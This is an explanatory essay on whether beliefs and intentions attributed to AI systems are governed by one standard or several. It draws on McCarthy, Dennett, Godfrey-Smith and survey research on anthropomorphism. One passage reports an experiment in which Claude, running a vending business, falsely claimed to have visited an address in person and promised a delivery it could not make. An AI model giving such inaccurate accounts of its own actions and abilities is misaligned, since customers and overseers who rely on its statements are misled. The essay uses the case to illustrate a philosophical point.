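# Whether attributing beliefs and intentions to AI systems requires one standard or several

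## What it means to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine

People often describe machines in the words they use for minds. A user might say that her AI calendar assistant "thinks the meeting is on Tuesday". An *ascription* is a statement or judgment that credits a system with a belief, desire or intention. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about when such ascriptions to machines are correct. The argument has moved from imaginary robots and thermostats to language models, the programs behind chatbots that people use every day, such as ChatGPT.

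Suppose that three people say the sentence about the same program. The first is a user who has just read a draft email that proposes Tuesday for a meeting that is on Wednesday. She is explaining the program's behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, as people do with one another every day, a practice philosophers call *folk psychology*. She wants an explanation that a colleague would understand at once and that helps her correct the mistake.

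A researcher studying a scheduling program might say that it "thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" to predict what it will do. If the ascription is good, the program will book a room for Tuesday, send its reminder on Monday and decline a clashing invitation. The researcher has reason to keep using the word "thinks" as long as it predicts the program's behavior better than other descriptions, such as "the program copies the latest date in the email thread".

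A philosopher says that a program believes something, or hesitates to say so, because she wants to know whether it has a mind. She may be trying to *naturalise* belief, which means explaining it in terms of facts that the natural sciences accept, such as causes, information and function. A corrected calendar or a successful forecast doesn't settle her question, unless believing something turns out to consist in being usefully or predictably describable as believing it.

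Everyday interpretation, scientific prediction and philosophical naturalisation share a vocabulary, but philosophers disagree about whether they should also share criteria for using it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that researchers in different disciplines use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" differently and risk talking past one another. These researchers' assumptions about meaning and representation, often unstated, also determine which evidence they count as relevant.

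### The basic terms

An *intentional state* is a state that is about something. Its *content* is what it is about, which speakers usually give with a that-clause. For example, the assistant's supposed belief has the content that the meeting is on Tuesday. Two beliefs can concern the same thing but differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but doesn't believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same planet. Likewise, an assistant might book a room for "the meeting with Dr Okafor" but not for "the meeting with the new director", even though Dr Okafor is the new director. Anyone who ascribes a belief about the meeting to the assistant has to choose between those descriptions.

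*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Philosophers use the word more broadly than it is ordinarily used, with no suggestion of doubt or religious faith, so even the conviction that one has a head counts as a belief. A *desire* can have the same content as a belief but relates to that content differently. If an AI assistant believes that a calendar has no clashes and there is one, the assistant is mistaken. If it wants the calendar to have no clashes, a clash doesn't make it mistaken but gives it a reason to move something.

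An *intention* adds commitment to a course of action. The assistant might favour a morning slot over an afternoon one without having settled on either. It intends to book the morning slot once it has settled on doing so and arranges its other steps around that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intending something for the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally, and one can be present without the others. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He foresees the poisoning without intending it, though on the encyclopedia's account he still poisons the household intentionally. An assistant that moves a meeting and so triggers forty notification emails raises the same issue of whether it intended the emails or only the new time.

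The word "intentional" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, which beliefs, hopes and fears all have. *Intending to act* is only one of the states with that property, so a machine could have states about the world without intending anything.

Being about something is also different from being conscious. People are conscious of only a few of their beliefs at any moment, and they don't lose the rest when they fall asleep. Some philosophers do tie belief to experience. Smithies, for instance, holds that to believe something is to feel conviction or to be disposed to feel it. But that theory needs an argument, because it doesn't follow from the definition of an intentional state. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about agency, that a system built on a language model could have some limited form of it without being conscious.

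The words a machine prints can be about something even if the machine has no intentional states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a biography that falls into a malfunctioning photocopier. The name "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet, because a causal chain links it to the biographer, even though the photocopier has no beliefs about him. A line on a screen reading "the meeting is on Tuesday" is about the meeting in at least this sense, but it takes further argument to establish whether the system has a belief about the meeting.

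### What "standard" can mean

A standard for ascribing beliefs may be *constitutive*, *evidential* or *pragmatic*. A constitutive standard defines what it is to have the belief. An evidential standard specifies what counts as good evidence that a system has the belief. A pragmatic standard specifies when the ascription is acceptable for the purpose at hand.

Mixing these up leads people to argue when they don't disagree. Suppose one engineer says the calendar program believes the meeting is on Tuesday, citing as evidence that it booked the room for that day and answered "Tuesday" to the same question in several wordings. Another replies that it believes no such thing, since booking rooms and answering questions isn't what a belief is. So far the first engineer has offered evidence, and the second has rejected a definition that the first never proposed. Similarly, a doctor who infers an infection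 from a high temperature isn't claiming that an infection is a high temperature. Without contradicting either engineer, their manager could tell them to write "the assistant believed it was Tuesday" in the incident report because everybody will understand it.

The engineers would have a real dispute if the first held that believing is nothing more than being disposed to book and answer in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that acting as though something is the case is normally fairly good evidence that one believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether the overall disposition to act so is the belief itself or only an outward sign of it.

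### Three accounts of believing

Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. In Lederman and Mahowald's formulation, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has such states explains its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, belongs to this family of views.

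Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, and in some versions to think and feel, in a characteristic pattern. Someone who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday will say so when asked, if they have a reason to, will prepare by Monday, and will be surprised if the room is empty on Tuesday. On this view, the internal machinery matters only so far as it produces the pattern.

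Representationalists hold that having a belief means having an internal representation with the right content. The system must also be able to use that representation to draw inferences and to work out how to get what it wants.

An example in the encyclopedia's entry on belief separates these views. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves entirely normally. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can already say that he believes tax returns are normally due on April 15. A representationalist may well guess the same, but that is a guess about what is in his head, and examining his insides could prove it wrong.

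Other philosophers deny that any robust fact makes these ascriptions true. *Instrumentalists* regard talk of beliefs as a useful device. In a milder form of the view, beliefs are real in the way that the equator is real. The equator is not a physical line, but saying that a country lies on it still says something true about where the country is. This view makes a pragmatic standard nearly the only one.

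### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights bit by bit to make the network better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each position $i$ the network computes

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

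the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained network might give "be" the highest probability. To write, the program selects a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

Most current models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list over many layers, mixing in information from other tokens according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model mainly study these intermediate numbers, called *activations*.

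Developers first train a *base model* on trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. It can plausibly continue any text but is poor at conversation. They then train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers. It behaves like an assistant only after this second stage.

"The assistant" can refer to a model, an instance or a persona, and a belief or intention correctly ascribed to one of these can be wrongly ascribed to another. The *model* is the trained network, which may be serving thousands of users at once. An *instance* is that network running on one particular text, such as a conversation. A *persona* is the character that the network plays in that text. Suppose a calendar assistant has been given emails that put a meeting on Tuesday, and the user tells it to play a muddled secretary who is sure the meeting is on Thursday. The persona says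 Thursday. The instance still has the emails in its text, and may use them to make the secretary's mistake convincing. The model's weights contain nothing about the meeting, because the developers fixed them before anybody arranged it.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was told to be a researcher and then asked "Who are you?" It replied that it was a researcher, but also that it had no personal experiences or emotions and drew on its training data. In another role, it called itself a large language model that was "also an engineer". When the experimenters pushed its activations away from the default assistant character, it denied being a language model. The network's weights were the same throughout, so it would be rash to treat any one answer as its settled view of itself.

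It is unclear how much of a chatbot's behaviour belongs to its persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that networks learn to simulate many characters in early training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is dealing with something like a character in a story the network generates. In its summary of the proposal, Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, says it is less sure how complete this explanation is, and in particular whether later training also gives the system goals of its own beyond the character's.

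It is hard to say what counts as one instance of a model. A company may process successive replies in one conversation on different computers, so if an instance were tied to a piece of hardware, a single chat would have several interlocutors. The company may also switch models partway through the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers identifies the interlocutor with a virtual entity bound to the thread of the conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a narrower unit, one model running on one conversation, even though a conversation that switches models would then involve more than one individual.

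### McCarthy's proposal of 1979

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made an early attempt to hold people and machines to a single standard. He called an ascription to a machine *legitimate* when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He called it *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. He doubted that it was ever logically required, even for humans.

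McCarthy's best-known example is a simple thermostat. He argued that it can have just three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its goal is that the room should be OK, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, so the ascription has very little use, but McCarthy maintained that it was legitimate, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

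Ascribing beliefs becomes useful with more complicated machines. McCarthy argued that it helps even when one has the complete program and could simulate it, because the program's current state is usually hard to observe, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and a description in terms of beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish. His example was a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. When it refuses to run someone's program, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota or just had his turn. An engineer can often test these hypotheses with little knowledge of the code.

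McCarthy also tried to say what makes a set of ascriptions good. Let $B(s,p)$ mean that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$. He thought it impossible to define $B$ directly for all machines, so he proposed a second-order definition, $\beta(W,M,B)$, which holds when $B$ is a good notion of belief for machine $M$ in world $W$. Under a good $B$, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, and its beliefs are as consistent as possible. The beliefs should change for intelligible reasons, such as a new observation, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. The ascriptions should also be economical, which is why we ascribe no beliefs to stones. The machine believes $p$ outright only if it believes $p$ under every reasonably good $B$. It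 need not store $p$ as a sentence, since $p$ is in the language of whoever ascribes the belief.

McCarthy thought it unlikely that two very different sets of beliefs would fit a machine of practical interest equally well, arguing that we would otherwise run into unresolvable ambiguities about our acquaintances. Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson both accepted that two interpretations can fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. McCarthy's argument is weaker for machines than for acquaintances, because it relies on long experience of people, and a new kind of machine may not be coherent in the way that people are.

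A larger uncertainty is what McCarthy's criterion means by "the same information". If we are told that a woman thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to turn up the heating, but also to fetch a jumper, to agree when somebody else complains, and probably to feel uncomfortable. The thermostat shares only the first. If the ascription conveys all of that about her, it conveys far less about the thermostat, and looks illegitimate by McCarthy's own test. He declined in advance to meet objections of the form "unless it also does X". He wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds", and he preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. That is a reasonable policy for an engineer, but it leaves open how much of the human pattern a machine can lack before "belief" stops conveying the same information.

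He was less definite about intention. He suggested that one sufficient condition is that the machine believes it will perform the action and could do otherwise. He noted that the philosopher David Armstrong also wanted a commitment to getting the thing done one way or another. He allowed that there might be good reasons to keep several versions of intention.

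## How people interpret machines in everyday life

McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful when it helps people understand or repair the machine. People usually have other aims too when they ascribe beliefs to one another, and they bring the same habits of speech to robots and chatbots.

### What everyday ascription is for

One aim of interpreting a machine is to predict what it will do. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, describes a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it heads for the kitchen, where its docking station is. Its owner expects it to recharge. If she remembers leaving a bin in front of the dock, she will move the bin. Treating the cleaner as though it wanted to recharge helps her predict what it will do and adjust her own actions accordingly.

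People often explain things that have already happened. "He thought he'd left the oven on" explains why a man turned back on his way to the station, and it would do so even if it didn't help us predict what he will do tomorrow.

People also ascribe beliefs to pass on information. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, reports the philosopher Christopher Gauker's proposal that ascribing a belief is basically an act of communication, a way of asserting something on another person's behalf. "Priya thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" may be a remark about the meeting, made to someone with no interest in Priya's mind. Gauker doubts that people use such ascriptions much for prediction. We mostly predict one another from past experience, social norms and known skills. For example, a passenger expects a bus driver to stop at a red light without thinking about the driver's beliefs.

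In court, whether a man knew that a gun was loaded can decide what crime he committed. The jury considers what he knew in order to judge a past act, not to predict what he will do next. People can ask similar questions about chatbots, such as whether one deliberately deceived a customer or just got the answer wrong.

People sometimes attribute attitudes to others, including machines, to try to change them. A parent who tells a child "you don't want to hurt your sister" may be trying to produce that wish rather than report it. Similarly, a user might tell a chatbot, "you care about getting dates right". The network continues the text it receives, so the sentence may make its replies more careful about dates, whether or not it was true when the user typed it. It would be odd to judge either remark by how well it predicts behavior.

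### Folk psychology as a model

*Folk Psychology as a Model* (Godfrey-Smith, 2005) explains how one vocabulary can serve such different aims. Godfrey-Smith sketched the idea in a 2004 chapter, *On Folk Psychology and Mental Representation*, which discusses Dennett at greater length.

For Godfrey-Smith, a scientific model is a hypothetical structure that scientists compare with a real system. Biologists, for instance, study natural selection by working out what would happen in simplified imaginary populations. Scientists must add any claim about how the model relates to the world. One scientist may use a model only to get the right outputs from given inputs, while another takes the same model to represent the real system's inner workings accurately. He calls these different *construals* of the model.

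He suggests that our everyday grasp of minds is a skill in using something like a model. Everyone knows the general pattern: people perceive and remember things, want things, and act accordingly. To interpret a particular person, we fill in particular beliefs and desires and see what follows. For much of this, it doesn't matter what, if anything, in the person's head corresponds to each belief or desire.

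How much internal states matter when people attribute beliefs and intentions depends on the purpose of the attribution. A driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left only needs to know where the car will go. A court that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired a shot wants to know what was going on inside him. Godfrey-Smith expects questions of responsibility to require stronger interpretations of such attributions than pure prediction does. If he is right, the user of a calendar assistant can say "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" and correct the date without any view about its internal states, but a court deciding whether a company's chatbot knew that its advice was false would probably need such a view.

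On Godfrey-Smith's account, many everyday ascriptions have no definite truth conditions, because the speaker hasn't settled on a construal. This is an unusual claim about meaning. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar pointed out to him that a sentence can keep one fixed meaning while people use it in many ways. Godfrey-Smith accepts this possibility but thinks that if the real standard for belief is demanding, we still need to explain why people find it so useful and unobjectionable to ascribe beliefs without any evidence that the standard has been met. If the standard is low, we need to explain why some settings seem to call for so much more.

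Godfrey-Smith describes a 2003 philosophy conference where the discussion had turned to very demanding conditions for having beliefs. Frank Jackson began a question by saying he found it obvious that some animals have beliefs. It seemed to Godfrey-Smith that much of the audience then remembered that they too ascribe beliefs to dogs and had just been using the word differently. He doubts that "belief" simply has two senses, because we might then need a third for three-year-old children, and perhaps more after that. The story fits his account well, but it is an anecdote about philosophers, and his hypothesis is about ordinary adults.

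### What studies of ordinary ascription measure

In a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, a few geometric shapes move about a screen. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that viewers saw a scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Presumably few of them believed that the shapes could feel fear.

The same difficulty affects research on robots. According to Datteri, researchers mainly show people pictures of a robot doing something and ask them to choose between a description that uses mental terms and one that doesn't. Suppose a participant picks "the cleaner wants to go to the kitchen". She may think the robot literally has a desire. She may think it has none, but that some state of its circuits makes "kitchen" a better word here than "bedroom". She may be playing along, as she would with a cartoon. Or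 she may be using the desire as a working assumption to predict what the robot will do, with no opinion about whether the assumption is true. Datteri notes that Dennett's intentional stance requires only that working assumption.

Someone can say figuratively that the robot cleaner wants to recharge, but it is hard to see how she could figuratively *judge* that it does. A high score on such a questionnaire therefore shows that people find mental language fitting for a robot, but it does not show how many of them believe the robot really has those mental states.

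Datteri complains that the questionnaires also reveal little about what people expect robots to do. A pedestrian at a crossing may believe that an approaching self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her. But she will step out only if she also assumes that it will act sensibly on that desire, and she may think that machines sometimes don't. Conversely, someone can predict that a thermostat will do whatever keeps the room at 20 degrees without supposing that it desires anything. Researchers who want to know whether ascriptions guide people's predictions therefore need to study the predictions too.

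*Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) uses a test from child psychology in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, people have to keep track of her belief even though it is now false. When a robot took Sally's place, some adults gave the wrong answer. They may have been unsure what a robot perceives or how it updates its information, which would be a doubt about robots rather than a failure to understand false belief.

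de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, looked for ascriptions in the way people explain what robots do. This has an advantage over a questionnaire, because an explanation can credit a robot with a belief without containing the word. "It went round the table because there was a cup on the floor" only works as the robot's reason if the robot had somehow registered the cup. It still doesn't settle how literally the speaker means it.

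*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a survey that asked participants which of 40 mental capacities language models have. Researchers use such lists partly because people find it hard to report directly what they think an AI system is. Participants' answers changed when the researchers presented language models as companions. The mental capacities people attribute to a system thus depend on what they have heard about it as well as on what they have seen it do.

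*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) cites two surveys on whether people think chatbots are conscious. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked participants how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and roughly two-thirds gave an answer above zero, a group that includes anyone who would not quite rule the idea out. The Collective Intelligence Project (2025) questioned more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, and about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Both surveys asked about consciousness, and a person may well think that a chatbot believes Paris is in France while being sure that it feels nothing.

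How people interpret machines also varies by culture. In the larger survey, Arabic speakers were more sceptical about conscious machines and southern Europeans were more open to them. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and others in which people judged interpretations of scenes with humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, a belief that objects can have spirits was associated with attributing thought to robots but had no effect on attributing emotion, while among Western participants it was associated with attributing emotion but had no effect on attributing thought. If these findings hold, people may not share a single everyday way of interpreting machines.

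People's actions can be better evidence than their questionnaire answers of how seriously they attribute mental states to a machine. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he tried to find it a lawyer. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls attributions like his *unironic*, meaning that the speaker would stand by them on reflection, and contrasts them with the *ironic* ones we make about characters in a novel. Many users of companion chatbots probably fall between the two and may not know how serious they are.

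### Inner causes or patterns of conduct

Even people who mean it literally when they attribute a belief may not have a definite idea of what a belief is. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko argues that ordinary speakers take beliefs to be internal causes of behaviour, though he denies that beliefs are real in that sense. On his account, people attribute a belief to someone on surface evidence, such as what the person says and does, and then tend to infer that an internal state, stored in the mind until circumstances activate it, causes this behaviour.

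Posłajko's main argument rests on the word "because". In "the branch broke because of the snow", it introduces a cause, and he thinks the simplest view is that it does the same in "she left early because she believed the trains were on strike". One critic replied that "because" can also introduce other kinds of explanation, as in "seven is prime because only 1 and itself divide it". Posłajko answers that this explanation is a priori, whereas the relation between people's reasons and their actions is contingent. He admits there is no quick argument for either side.

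Komorowska-Mach reports the opposing view of the philosopher Devin Curry, who draws on Gilbert Ryle. According to Curry, when we mention a person's belief, we state her reason for acting, not the cause of her action. We place the action in a wider pattern of things she is disposed to do, and so learn something about what she is like.

Komorowska-Mach accepts neither view. She agrees with Posłajko that people assume something inside a person causes her behaviour, but sees no good evidence that they picture it as a collection of separate beliefs. Infants treat a repeated reach as aimed at a particular object well before there is evidence that they distinguish beliefs from desires. In her view, adults too start from a rich overall impression of another person's perspective, which they have to divide into that-clauses to put into words. Philosophers then mistake these divisions for the speaker's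 theory of the mind. She compares explaining behaviour by beliefs to saying "branches break because it is windy", which gives a causal explanation even though nobody who says it thinks there is an object called windiness. Similarly, people don't ask exactly how many beliefs a man has about his job.

The comparison with wind weakens Posłajko's argument by showing that "because" can be causal without picking out a separate inner item. In his reply, he accepts much of Komorowska-Mach's account and agrees that it would be unreasonable to interpret ordinary talk as treating beliefs like solid objects. He still thinks such talk commits speakers to stored internal states, but he concedes, in response to anthropological evidence cited by another critic, Kalis, that this commitment may be peculiar to Western culture. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, and neither side has data that would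 settle it. Komorowska-Mach doubts that an ordinary survey could settle it, because the questions or the researchers' interpretation of the answers would impose philosophers' categories on the participants.

The choice between accounts of belief makes a practical difference when the believer is a machine. Suppose a user says that a calendar assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday. Engineers then find no separate internal state for that belief, although the assistant still books rooms and answers questions as before. On Curry's view, the user was right because she was describing a pattern in the assistant's behaviour. On Komorowska-Mach's view, she was also right, provided that the system's overall internal organisation accounts for that behaviour. Komorowska-Mach writes that talk of a language model's beliefs tracks stable regularities that guide what it does, and doesn't imply that its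 architecture contains a separate item for each belief. On Posłajko's view, the user had good grounds for using the word but probably drew a false conclusion about what was inside the system. He considers this a partial error that gives people no reason to stop talking about beliefs.

### Three frameworks for public ascription

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* asks whether current AI systems have any mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to ascribe such states to them. To compare three ways of answering, it sets aside consciousness and the harder theories of what makes a mental state about something.

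On the *mindless machines* view, the answer to both questions is no. A common argument for this view is that a language model merely predicts the next word, so describing it as having beliefs adds nothing. According to the paper, however, nearly any complicated system can be described at several levels, as the cognitive scientist David Marr argued. For example, one can describe the human sense of temperature as a way of telling whether it is too hot or too cold, as a comparison of signals from warm- and cold-sensitive cells, or as activity in particular nerves. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant.

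The paper grants that the mechanism behind behaviour matters for some mental concepts. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many perform accurately when asked to rotate an object in their minds. We say that they do the task without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. The paper calls such concepts *deep* and includes nausea and pain among them. It treats belief and desire as comparatively *shallow*, because we ascribe them based on stable behaviour and care less about how a system produces it. This view is closer to Curry's than to Posłajko's. If ordinary speakers take a belief to be a stored inner cause, their concept of belief is deeper than the paper suggests.

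Under the *mere roleplay* view, chatbots have no mental states, but users may talk as if they did, just as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. The paper develops this position from a more cautious proposal by Shanahan and colleagues (2023). It argues that people probably can't keep up this attitude, because companies often design companion apps such as Replika to wear it down. It also argues that the comparison with fiction is incomplete. An improvising actor's furious character is coherent because the actor intends to play somebody furious. If nothing behind a chatbot's character intends anything, we need another explanation of how the character keeps to its goals, takes in new information and cooperates with other programs. According to the paper, training on human writing is a plausible explanation for base models, whose tone and personality drift, but a less plausible one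 for the steadier assistants that developers make from them. This is a reason to look for something belief-like in the system, but doesn't prove that the system has it.

The paper most favours treating chatbots as *minimal cognitive agents*, with limited beliefs, desires and intentions and perhaps little else. It proposes comparing beliefs along several dimensions instead of asking only whether a system has them. These might include how far a belief responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs already vary considerably in these respects, from religious convictions to a passing belief about where one left one's glasses. A chatbot's belief about a user's meeting might combine freely with others in reasoning but carry no emotion and last only as long as the conversation. A chess program's "beliefs" would apply only to chess.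 The paper allows that a search for something common to human and machine belief might still find nothing.

### The everyday standard and where it misleads

On the available evidence, the everyday standard is roughly that a speaker may say a system believes something if this makes sense of a fairly stable pattern in what it says and does, and if saying so serves her purpose. She should withdraw the claim if the system's later behavior no longer fits it. When blame or serious trust depends on the answer, she needs to know more, probably including something about the system's internal workings. This standard is mainly pragmatic, but it includes an evidential one. It leaves open what a belief consists in, and ordinary speakers may have no settled view about that. This formulation draws more on philosophers' observations of how people talk than on the surveys, few of which asked about belief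 directly.

The standard works well among people because a person who fits part of the pattern usually fits the rest. If a colleague agrees on Monday that the meeting has moved to Wednesday, she will normally still know it on Tuesday. A chatbot may also agree and use the new date correctly for the rest of the conversation, but unless the product has some form of memory, it won't have that date in a new conversation the next day. The user was justified in saying that the chatbot knew the date, but wrong to expect it to retain the date as a person normally would.

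Fluent speech makes such mistakes more likely. Freire and colleagues coin the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a humanlike mind in well-formed text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer, because people normally rely on what others say to learn what they think. They add that this doesn't make every ascription to a machine mistaken.

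*Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claude claimed that it had visited an address in person and that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. If a human shopkeeper had said they would do this, it would be good evidence of an intention. But Claude had no way to make the delivery, and a customer who relied on its statement would have received nothing.

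The harm is greater when users act on more than a date. The same paper warns that people who wrongly credit an AI companion with mental states may trust it too much or neglect their friends. Users can also misplace blame. "The chatbot lied to me" is an adequate way to describe a bad answer about a refund, and the customer who says it may mean very little by it. But if she holds the chatbot responsible, she may never ask what the company knew about its system's errors.

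## Predictive usefulness as a test of belief

People ascribe beliefs to machines in order to explain, blame, persuade and predict. Researchers mostly want to predict, which has the advantage that anyone can check the result. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably, and over a wide range, by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, being predictable in this way is what makes a system a believer, rather than just evidence that it is one.

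### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three strategies, or *stances*, for predicting what something will do. Suppose a woman is playing chess against a program on her laptop and wants to predict its next move.

She could take the *physical stance*, which means finding out what the laptop is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook does this when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle this method works for everything, but here it would mean tracking the electrical state of billions of transistors.

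From the *design stance*, she would ignore the hardware and assume that the program will do what its programmers designed it to do. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries. If she had the source code, she could work through the program's steps, which might be to list the legal moves, look several moves ahead, score the resulting positions and choose the best. If the program examines millions of positions, she will never finish. The method would also mislead her if the laptop were faulty, just as an alarm clock's design is no guide to its behaviour when it is full of liquid helium.

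The *intentional stance* is much quicker. The player first decides to treat the program as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation: where the pieces stand, how they move, and that if it takes her knight it will lose a rook a few moves later. She also works out what it ought to want, which is to win and to keep its pieces while doing so. Finally, she predicts that the program will leave the knight alone, because an agent with those beliefs and desires would.

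Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires. The predictor assumes that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. She also assumes that it has the desires it ought to have, which for a person include survival, food and comfort. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually relies on other beliefs that are true. A man may wrongly think that his train leaves at six because he correctly remembers that a friend told him so. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises this downward as the evidence requires. If the woman's opponent is a program that looks only two moves ahead, she should expect it to walk into a trap four moves deep.

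The intentional stance seldom predicts the exact move in a chess game, but Dennett estimated in *Real Patterns* (1991) that it usually rules out ninety per cent of the legal moves. It can also narrow the possibilities outside chess. Nobody can predict a politician's exact words from her beliefs and desires, but it may be easy to predict that she will side with the unions against her party.

### Better than which other description?

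Correct predictions aren't enough to justify attributing beliefs to a system. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it adds no predictive power. We already knew what the lectern would do, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. His criterion therefore requires an attribution to predict better than the other descriptions we could use.

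It is unclear what "better" means here. If it means more accurate in principle, physics always gives the better prediction, so nothing has beliefs. If it means better for the person making the prediction, whether something has beliefs depends on who that person is. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour using the design stance, while someone who doesn't understand machines may prefer to think of it as wanting the room warm. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so clever that they could predict all human behaviour from physics alone. They would need the intentional stance for us no more than engineers need it for thermostats, which raises the question of whether we would have beliefs from their point of view.

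Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, but they would not see that countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. He adds a contest between a Martian and a human being. Both hear a woman say on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every near-collision on the road, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

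On this reading, the intentional stance works better when it captures a regularity with a tiny fraction of the effort a physical description would take and an acceptable loss of accuracy. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

### Useful to ascribe and really there

*Real Patterns* makes the idea of an objective regularity more exact. Dennett takes a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black, so the rows together form five black squares, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether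 or not anyone has found it.

He then moves to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Nothing in this world is hidden, and anyone can predict it perfectly by applying the rule. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess against itself. Such an arrangement would cover about ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict the next configuration by working out white's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break it.

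This example shows the difference between what is useful to ascribe to a system and what the system really has. If nobody ever recognises the chess player, the description "it wants to protect its queen" has been useful to no one, but by Dennett's standard the pattern was there all along. A description can also be popular without matching any real pattern. Plenty of people use astrology, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns it claims to find, although some have by selling them.

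Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. Physicists are right to take centres of gravity seriously because they help represent real forces, even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. The "lost sock centre", his name for the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but of no interest to anyone.

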